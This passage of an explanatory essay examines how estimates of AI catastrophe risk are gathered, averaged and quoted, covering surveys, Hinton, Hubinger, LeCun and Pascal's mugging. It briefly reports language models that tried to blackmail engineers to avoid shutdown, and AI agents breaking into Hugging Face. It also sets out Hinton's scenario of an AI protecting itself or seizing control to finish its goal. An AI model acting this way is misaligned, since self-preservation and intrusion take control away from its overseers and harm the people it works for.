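The same thing happens more slowly when people choose careers. A student who concludes that AI will probably be safe has little reason to make a career of AI safety, so many safety researchers will be worried whether or not the danger is real. They may still be right, and they have usually studied the arguments more than anyone else. But the worry of most safety researchers is much weaker evidence of danger than it would be if they had been assigned to the field at random. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

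Dropouts may have added to the imbalance. About 51% of the tournament's experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts who stay in such an unusual project for months are more open than most to strange ideas, including human extinction this century.

Selection can also make surveys of AI researchers understate the risk. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, and so never publish at the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveyed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That optimism could lead them to expect advanced AI sooner and to expect less harm from it.

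Commercial interests could distort the answers in either direction. An employee with shares in an AI company loses money if fear of AI leads to strict regulation, but warning that the company's next model could be dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts may work for organisations with such interests. They kept individual answers anonymous, which removes the incentive to please an employer but not the tendency to judge one's own work favourably. Employees of leading companies may also know about unreleased models they can't discuss.

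Superforecasters have less at stake, but most know less about the subject. They earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and in the tournament many seem to have missed a recent jump in AI's mathematics scores. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists couldn't distinguish between 24 technical risks. They accept that this choice may have made their survey's probabilities less accurate, since specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

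### Median, mean and geometric mean

The method used to combine experts' answers into a single number can matter as much as the sample of experts. Suppose five experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, and the mean is about 12.2%. The geometric mean of odds, the method behind Bates's 1.6%, gives about 1%.

The next table shows what happens when one of the five gives a more extreme answer.

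| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| The same, with 50% raised to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| The same, with 0.01% lowered to one in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.1% |

A careless or dishonest answer at either end can't move the median, so someone who writes 99% to frighten politicians has no more influence than someone who writes 11%. This is probably the best protection for a survey of thousands of strangers, and most of the surveys described above report medians. But the median ignores how far apart people are. In the example, it would stay at 1% even if the two higher answers were both 99%. It also depends heavily on the people in the middle. In a group split about evenly between 0.1% and 20%, a few extra members on one side could change the median by a factor of 200.

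The mean is the right answer if one of the five experts is correct and each is equally likely to be the one, because the overall probability is then a fifth of the sum of their figures. If each expert's risks from AI and from other causes sum to that expert's total, the mean risks will also sum to the mean total, whereas the medians may not.

The weakness of the mean is that high answers dominate it. The expert who says 50% contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points, and perhaps nobody has checked whether that expert is as reliable as the other four. High answers also pulled the mean up to 16.2% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, where the median was 5%. A reader should prefer a figure below the mean if they think many of the high answers were careless, but not just because 16.2% sounds too high.

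When experts' answers are combined with the geometric mean of odds, one expert whose odds are ten times too high and another whose odds are ten times too low cancel out. This suits a question on which people disagree by factors of thousands. The result is also the same whether new evidence is applied before or after the answers are combined. Suppose all five experts see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. Updating each expert and then taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 9.3%, as does updating the old combined figure. With the ordinary mean, updating the experts first gives 31%, while updating the combined 12.2% gives 58%. These two figures agree only if the average taken after updating gives more weight to the experts who had thought the evidence more likely.

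However, very low answers can dominate the geometric mean. In the last row of the table, one person's switch from 0.01% to one in a billion cuts the combined risk by a factor of ten, though hardly anyone has good enough reasons for such a low answer to justify that much influence. An answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other answers are. At least one in twenty of the 1,321 researchers answered 0%, and some answered 100%, whose odds are infinite. The geometric mean of their odds is therefore undefined unless an analyst first replaces those answers with less extreme ones, and the choice of replacements would affect the result.

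The choice of method matters most when the groups' estimates are far apart. For the tournament's 12% and 2%, the mean is 7% and the geometric mean of odds is 5%, a difference that would affect few decisions. For the adversarial collaboration's 20% and 0.12%, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The mean is easier to defend for calculating an expected loss when either group might be right. The median better describes what a typical respondent believes.

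No kind of average accounts for evidence that the experts haven't shared with each other. Suppose two experts start from a prior of 1%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each now estimates 9.2%, so any average of the two is also 9.2%. But someone who had both pieces would multiply the prior odds by 100 and estimate about 50%. If the experts had found the same piece, 9.2% would be correct. The probabilities alone don't show which of these happened, so organisers need to collect the experts' reasons too.

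### More experts and fatter tails

Adding people to a survey helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n people is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 AI models are equivalent to about two independent forecasters. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, AI Impacts' 2,778 researchers are equivalent to about ten. These correlations are invented, since nobody can measure errors on an event that hasn't happened. But the errors of people who read the same papers and use the same AI systems are unlikely to have a correlation close to zero, so a survey like AI Impacts' is probably much less informative than the number of respondents suggests.

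When experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging 100 of them makes the typical error ten times smaller, because very large errors are rare. In a distribution with fat tails, enormous errors are common enough to spoil the average. In the standard extreme case, the Cauchy distribution, the average of 100 errors is as widely spread as a single error. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large collection of expert forecasts with known outcomes, from several fields and decades, and found that errors in single-number forecasts looked very fat-tailed. In such cases, adding experts or making the group more diverse made the average worse.

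Suppose five people forecast the number of deaths AI will cause this century. Four say 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million, and the fifth says 8 billion. The mean is 1.6 billion, which is far from all five forecasts. A larger group would be more likely to include someone like the fifth person.

Cooke's remedy is to ask each expert for probabilities for a range of outcomes, and to combine those. Larger and more diverse groups did improve the combined result for forecasts of this kind. His warning therefore applies most directly to questions such as how many people AI will kill or when AGI will arrive. A probability of catastrophe is already the kind of forecast he recommends, because it divides 100% between two outcomes. It can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, but it can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Five probabilities for one threshold also reveal little about smaller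 disasters. The Delphi study came closer to his advice by having experts spread their 100 points over five levels of harm.

Cooke got even better results by giving more weight to experts who had done well on questions with known answers. That is hard to do for AI catastrophes. Experts could instead be weighted by their accuracy on short-range questions, but in the 2022 tournament this accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so the weighting would probably have changed the combined estimates very little.

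## Reading a public figure's number: Geoffrey Hinton and others

Surveys collect thousands of answers to a fixed question, but most people hear about AI risk from a few famous individuals, who give their estimates in interviews and short posts. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is probably the most quoted. He left Google in 2023 because he had become worried about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI.

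### Hinton's statements since 2023

Hinton's figures look steadier than they are, because he has attached them to different outcomes and different dates.

| Date | Figure | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| Later in 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophe | None |
| June 2024 | Above 50% as his own view, 10% to 20% allowing for other people's | "The existential threat" | None |
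| December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| Spring 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI takes over | None |
| July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Twenty years |
| September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | About ten years |

Later news reports credit Hinton with the 2023 figure of about 10%. The words "not inconceivable" come from a CBS interview. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* shows that he laughed, declined to say more, and added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen. He worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible. He also said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

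He gave the December 2024 figure on BBC Radio 4. His reason, quoted by ZME Science, was that he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His only example was a baby controlling its mother, and he thought evolution had put a lot of work into that. In 2025 he gave the same 10% to 20% for AI taking over, a broader outcome than extinction, and TechSpot quotes him calling the estimate "just a wild guess". The July 2025 figure comes from Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a summary of a public interview.

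On 9 September 2026 Hinton appeared on the BBC programme Newsnight. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reports that he broadly agreed with another researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of disaster within ten years. He called 10% not unreasonable, but said that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate and that it would be silly to say only 1%. He had once thought the disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten or less.

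Between December 2024 and September 2026, Hinton's headline figure stayed the same or fell slightly, but the implied risk per year went up. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is a higher yearly rate than even 20% over thirty. This may be reading too much into casual remarks, and on Newsnight he was reacting to someone else's number. Still, the increase fits what he said about timing, because someone who starts to expect dangerous AI sooner should raise their estimate of the risk over the next ten years, even if their overall estimate stays the same.

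Hinton also gives deadlines for acting on the danger, which are different from the time horizon of a catastrophe forecast. After briefing US senators in September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, and in October he spoke of having "a couple of years to adapt".

### An inside judgement, an adjustment and a round number

In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with the evaluation group METR, Hinton said he put the risk above 50% but didn't give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. He thought 10% to 20% was plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

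Forecasters call the first kind of figure an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered view. The adjustment is ordinary good practice, since other informed people may have noticed something he missed. Suppose his own figure was 50% and he thought the others averaged 5%, the usual median in surveys of AI researchers. To reach 10% to 20% by a weighted average, he would have had to give his own view 11% to 33% of the weight. That is a lot of deference from someone who helped invent the technology, though he may have had a different group in mind.

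The 10% to 20% figure is closer to what Hinton would bet on, but anyone combining several experts' opinions needs the figure above 50%, because the lower one already takes the other experts' views into account. For example, if Hinton's own view is taken as 50%, averaging it equally with a group's estimate of 5% gives 27.5%. Using 15%, the middle of his public range, gives 10% instead, because the group's opinion is counted twice. The error grows if members of the group also adjusted their answers after hearing Hinton's.

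By 2026 he was using the number more loosely. Someone who says that 10% is reasonable, that 1% is silly and that nobody can calculate the number is saying roughly that the risk is well above negligible and well short of certain. Reading 10% as distinct from 8% or 15% would be a mistake.

Hinton's reasons are much more specific than his number. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) describes an interview in which Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people was the best way. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But it might still protect itself so it could finish the job, or take control from humans because that was the easiest way to get things done. These are reasons to think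 the danger is real, but they don't make 10% a better estimate than 3% or 30%.

### The exchange with Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, attacked the 10% figure on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful, saying for example that young people might skip college because they feared AI would leave them without jobs, though that worry is more about forecasts of unemployment than of extinction. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), reports that he complained similarly about predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years.

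Hinton answered in an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they were told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The two men hardly disagree on the narrow point about science. A month before Huang's interview, Hinton told CNN that estimates like his own were a "wild guess" because there wasn't enough evidence to calculate a precise one. Huang seems to treat the lack of a calculation as a reason to stop talking about the danger. But no one has calculated a low probability either, so the lack of a calculation is at least as good a reason to worry.

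Huang's remark about Hinton's record is an exaggeration. Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was wrong, but a 10% to 20% chance of extinction by the 2050s can't have proved wrong by 2026. Hinton said in the Guardian interview that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack supports his claim that AI can pursue a goal in ways its makers didn't want, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone.

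The bus comparison is a good argument for caution even if the 10% is badly wrong, since nobody would board at 1% either. But it poorly describes where the number came from. Bus companies have accident records, so a passenger who hears "10%" will naturally assume that someone has counted crashes. Hinton's example therefore encourages the reading that Huang objects to.

### Hubinger, Amodei and LeCun

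Two weeks before Huang spoke, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios counted more than 110 million views of his announcement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave according to human goals and values), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and that he thought "it is >10% within the next decade".

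Hubinger's stated reason was that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) adds that he considered the risk from existing models low and feared AI might soon improve itself, but did not explain how it would kill everyone. In his earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he was also worried about later systems. He thought most current language models were pretty well aligned, and he would probably even prefer what one of them, Claude 3 Opus, would want on full reflection to what a typical human would want.

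He didn't say in the post how likely he thought superintelligence was by 2036. His figure would imply a risk of more than 20% once superintelligence existed if he thought there was an even chance of someone building it by then, but little more than 10% if he thought that almost certain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include extinction, but also a permanent dictatorship or a war. In a 2023 podcast he had given a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He said this combined the danger from the AI itself, the danger of people, organisations or countries misusing it, and the danger of it causing conflict between them. So his range covers causes of catastrophe that Hubinger's post doesn't mention, and outcomes that many people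 would survive.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has put the risk below 0.01%, less than a thousandth of Hubinger's figure. He said AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Taken literally, that implies a risk far below 0.01%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, which is a hundred times lower. LeCun may have meant only that the risk was too small to bother with.

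LeCun's main argument is that intelligence alone won't make a machine want to survive or dominate anyone. Animals have those drives because evolution selected for them, and AI developers could leave them out. Hinton accepts that an AI may have no built-in wish to survive, but thinks almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off before achieving it. In the July 2025 interview, he pointed to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown. Those cases count against the idea that AIs protect themselves only if someone designs them to. They don't show that developers can't remove this behavior, and LeCun's number depends mostly on the assumption that they can.

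Bengio is unusual in having said how he reached his figure, which lets readers see which part they disagree with. In 2023 he gave about 20% for a catastrophic outcome, citing a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that the AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. Multiplying those gives more than 25%, a little higher than the 20% he reported, perhaps because he thought some attacks would fall short of catastrophe.

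### How the numbers change in retelling

Hubinger's figure was misreported within days. Coxon had written that people building AI believed it could kill us all "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger had written "within the next decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credits Coxon with Hubinger's number and gives it Coxon's date, though the summary below reports both men's statements correctly. 凤凰网 also credited the number to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

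Changing the date makes the claim much stronger. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% chance over ten years from September 2026 works out to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's own figure for 2030 might be lower, since he thought current models posed little risk.

Hubinger's post put the risk at "more than 10%", but Maxwell's headline gave it as "10%". This turned a minimum into an estimate, since someone who believed the risk was 60% could truthfully have written the post. Maxwell's opening paragraph also says that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in the post. If Hubinger had meant that condition, his overall figure would be lower. For example, with an even chance of proper safeguards, and no danger if they were in place, it would be 5%.

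The word "could" is also ambiguous. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that a system will be able to, which is less alarming than a 10% chance that it will do so. Hubinger almost certainly meant that it would happen, but some of the headlines can be read either way.

A table by Shendruk includes Amodei's range and defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, but neither of Amodei's statements was limited to extinction. Scribner, by contrast, describes Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of "societal collapse", a milder outcome than the extinction discussed in the December 2024 interview.

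People who want to raise the alarm also quote selectively. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes Hinton's figure of more than 50% but not the 10% to 20% he gave with it. The page does label the higher figure as his personal estimate. In the same session, Hinton wrongly attributed a confidence of 99.999% to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the book's authors. The website corrects this and calls that degree of confidence "insane".

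### What listeners hear

Many AI researchers use a percentage only to report how strongly they believe something. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that the public takes it to mean more. Most percentages people see, such as those in rain forecasts, polls or the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume that an expert's percentage about their own field does too. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who says that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the adviser had honestly believed the number.

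Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, goes further and says researchers should warn people without giving numbers. He points out that during COVID-19 epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. He also objects that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. That seems beside the point, because longer experience wouldn't supply the missing data. Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and still calls his figure a wild guess. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and says speakers are asking readers to trust their reputation instead of a method.

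The critics are probably right that a bare percentage sounds like a measurement, though Valentine and Gold argue from everyday experience and don't test what readers understood. A listener who mistakes Hubinger's 10% for a measurement, rather than an informed opinion, may simply adopt it instead of comparing it with LeCun's opinion and asking what each man knows.

But a warning without a number can be read in very different ways. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, warned during the September controversy of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). One reader could take "meaningful" as 1% and another as 40%. Christiano had been much clearer in 2023, when he gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten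 years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by then. Those numbers were also guesses, but they showed that he thought the most likely disasters would leave most people alive.

Valentine suggests giving the number along with its weakness: there are no good models, researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, and if forced to choose, the speaker would say 20%. He admits that people who quote the number rarely include these caveats. Hinton, for example, called his figure a wild guess at least twice, but it is usually quoted without that description. Valentine also suggests quoting a survey, which hides the speaker's own view, or declining to give a figure while saying the risk is far too high.

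If Anyone Builds It instead objects that a single number hides what people might do about the danger. One person may say 80% because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If everyone assumes the second person thinks catastrophe is unavoidable, the high number could discourage the effort that would have prevented it. The site prefers separate probabilities of catastrophe for different responses by society. It also criticizes trading p(doom) figures "like baseball cards", since even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. That last argument works only for readers who already give the 5% estimate some credence.

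The speakers' motives are another reason for doubt. Axios notes that some people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon said the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Huang thinks some of the alarm helps sell cybersecurity, but he makes his own money from the chips that run AI. Any of them could be sincere, and readers can't use a suspected motive to work out how much too high or too low a number is.

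### A checklist

Most of the examples here come from If Anyone Builds It's collection of quotations.

- What exactly would have to happen? Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind answered "like 20 percent or something" to a question about the chance that she personally would die from AI before 2100.
- By when? Emad Mostaque, who founded the company Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period".
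- What does the number assume? In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said maybe 5% or maybe 50%, but he was talking about the year after something like human-level AI arrives.
- Is it the speaker's own judgement, or one already adjusted towards other people's?
- Is it an estimate, a minimum or a range? Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, accepted an interviewer's range of 10% to 90%, which rules out very little.
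- What reasons came with it, and would they support a number half or twice the size?
- How old is it? Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier.
- Do the speaker's original words match the headline?

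## Multiplying a tiny probability by a very large loss

Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its loss. If several outcomes are possible, the forecaster does this for each one and adds the results. Hinton's 10% and LeCun's 0.01% differ by a factor of 1,000, so for the same loss, the expected losses do too. An error in either probability would change the expected loss by the same factor.

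A tenfold error in a probability hardly matters when the possible loss is small. A homeowner who overestimates the chance of a burst pipe by that much wastes a little money on insurance. When the possible loss is the death of everyone, the same error can change the expected number of deaths by hundreds of millions.

### Eight million lives

In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had helped write the taxonomy of ways AI could kill everyone, won a Fields Medal and promptly gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute, although he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains the case for joining in, which is that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

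His figure is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. Multiplying 0.001 by the roughly 8.3 billion people alive gives 8.3 million. If he meant a thousandth of a 5% risk, the answer would be only 415,000.

Suppose the mathematicians achieve only a thousandth of the reduction in risk that Gowers imagined, or one in a million. They would still save 8,300 lives in expectation, which is a lot for a small group of people.

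The loss is much larger if future generations count. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that the far future could hold vastly more good and bad than the near future, partly because it could last so long. If 100 million people are born every year for another million years, 100 trillion people will be born in that time.

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, 100 trillion future people |
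|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | 100 billion |
| One in a million | 8,300 | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |

With future people included, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth twelve times as much as Gowers's original figure. Many people would reject the last column because they think someone who never exists has lost nothing. The column also applies only to extinction, since the survivors of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could still have descendants. The million years is a guess, and anyone who finds the answer too small can assume a billion years instead, which would offset a probability a thousand times lower.

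### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven was worth more than anything on earth. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) showed that a similar problem arises with finite stakes. In its example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

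The arrows are a compact way to write enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

The victim thinks the stranger is lying, but has to estimate the probability that he isn't. A standard way to make Occam's razor precise is to assign a probability of about 2^−K to a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe. If the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, its probability is about 1 in 10^301. But a number like 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe. Multiplying it by 1 in 10^301 barely changes it, so the expected deaths from refusing outweigh five dollars and everything else the victim cares about. A few more symbols can make the threat incomparably bigger while making the story only slightly less probable.

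One reader replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. The cancellation would have to be almost perfect, because even a difference of 1 in 10^300 between the two probabilities leaves an enormous number of expected deaths. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He was more worried about an AI that followed the calculation without such doubts.

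*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of seeing the money at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. An ordinary promise becomes less believable as the amount grows, and Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the man even has 20,000 livres.

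The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger both has these powers and will keep his promise. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. That is worth 100 days in expectation, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

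Philosophers call the view that leads him to pay "fanaticism". Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) states a version for disasters in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Someone who accepts this should be willing to suffer a guaranteed loss, however great, to remove a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe.

### Fifty thousand trades

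Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the obvious response, ignoring very small probabilities, is harder than it sounds. In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

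| Trades made | Years of happy life promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10^2,302 | 10% |
| 9,206 | 10^9,206 | 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Below 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

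Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of such choices must be unattractive in one of three ways. It can be reckless and accept every trade. It can be timid and refuse some trade, so that at some point no gain, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Or it can rank each ticket above the one before but not the last above the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They don't explore this third option much and aren't inclined to take it.

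They also have an argument against timidity that doesn't start near certainty. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10,000 lives, but if you win, there is a 1% chance that the mechanism fails and saves only 999. The next offer raises the prize to 100,000 lives, with the same 1% chance of a failure that saves only 998. Each offer looks like a clear improvement on the last. After a thousand of them, the prize is 10^1,003 lives, a failure saves nobody, and the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. On a timid theory, this final raffle can be no better than the original, though every step seemed obviously worth taking.

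Recklessness has problems too. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Any prize the player wins is finite, so a reckless player would always swap it for another go. Reckless people should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward, which is the reasoning behind Pascal's original wager.

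### Ways to refuse the mugger

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended treating probabilities below some cut-off as zero. He named this view, which Beckstead and Thomas describe, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that very improbable cases should count as having no chance. But any outcome can be split into more specific, less probable ones. The chance that AI will kill everyone by one particular method on one particular Tuesday is below any sensible cut-off. Someone who ignored each such possibility separately would ignore the whole risk, even if it added up to 5%.

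Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the two ends, up to some total probability such as one in a million, except to break ties. A 5% risk of extinction then counts however finely it is divided into separate outcomes. But the fix has absurd results. Creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it. Similarly, preventing extinction could matter less than preventing a bruise that was a trillionth of a percent more likely. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either recommends some fanatical gambles or leads to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

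A cut-off may also change less than its supporters hope. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that people who treat very small probabilities as zero should still give most weight to how their actions affect the far future, a view called longtermism.

Another response is to put an upper limit on value. If a billion happy years are already nearly as good as anything can be, the mugger can't offer Pascal enough to make up for a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. But then a second of discomfort can outweigh almost any benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss where heads gives 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. If 10^10 years is already close to the upper limit, a person should refuse to raise the prize for heads to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails.

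An upper limit would also make the value of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe's total value is already near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Applying the same reasoning to disasters requires a limit on how bad things can get, so that after enough deaths, further deaths hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a limit on good outcomes.

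A more practical approach is to doubt the estimate of the expected value itself. In Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the adjustment is

adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

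where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose projects of a certain cost save 10 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone claims that a new project will save 1,000 lives, and the typical error in such claims is also 1,000. Then w is about 0.0001, and the donor should expect 10.1 lives. If the claim is a million lives with a typical error of a million, the donor should expect only 10.0001. A bigger promise now makes less difference, which is what the victim of a mugging needs.

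That result depends on the bell-shaped prior, which makes a project that saves a million lives practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Some projects have saved millions of lives, including the eradication of smallpox. With a prior that allows for rare, enormous successes, a large claim would be discounted much less. Discounting Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion could also adjust for his doubts twice, because that figure is supposed to be his considered probability, with his doubts already included.

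The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more specific correction, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. In a world of 3^^^^3 people, hardly anyone could decide the fate of all the others, so the probability of being that person should fall in proportion to the number affected, and the size of the threat then cancels out. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss such a claim even when it was probable enough to act on. Under the penalty, even an engineer watching an asteroid approach would find it very hard to believe that anyone alive today could save 100 trillion future people.

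### The dismal theorem

The mugger's victim multiplies one tiny probability by one enormous loss. Most real risks have a range of possible losses, each with its own probability, and the expected loss depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the losses grow. The invented examples below each start from a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people.

| Deaths | Chance if disasters ten times as deadly are 20 times rarer | Expected deaths | Chance if they are 5 times rarer | Expected deaths |
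|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
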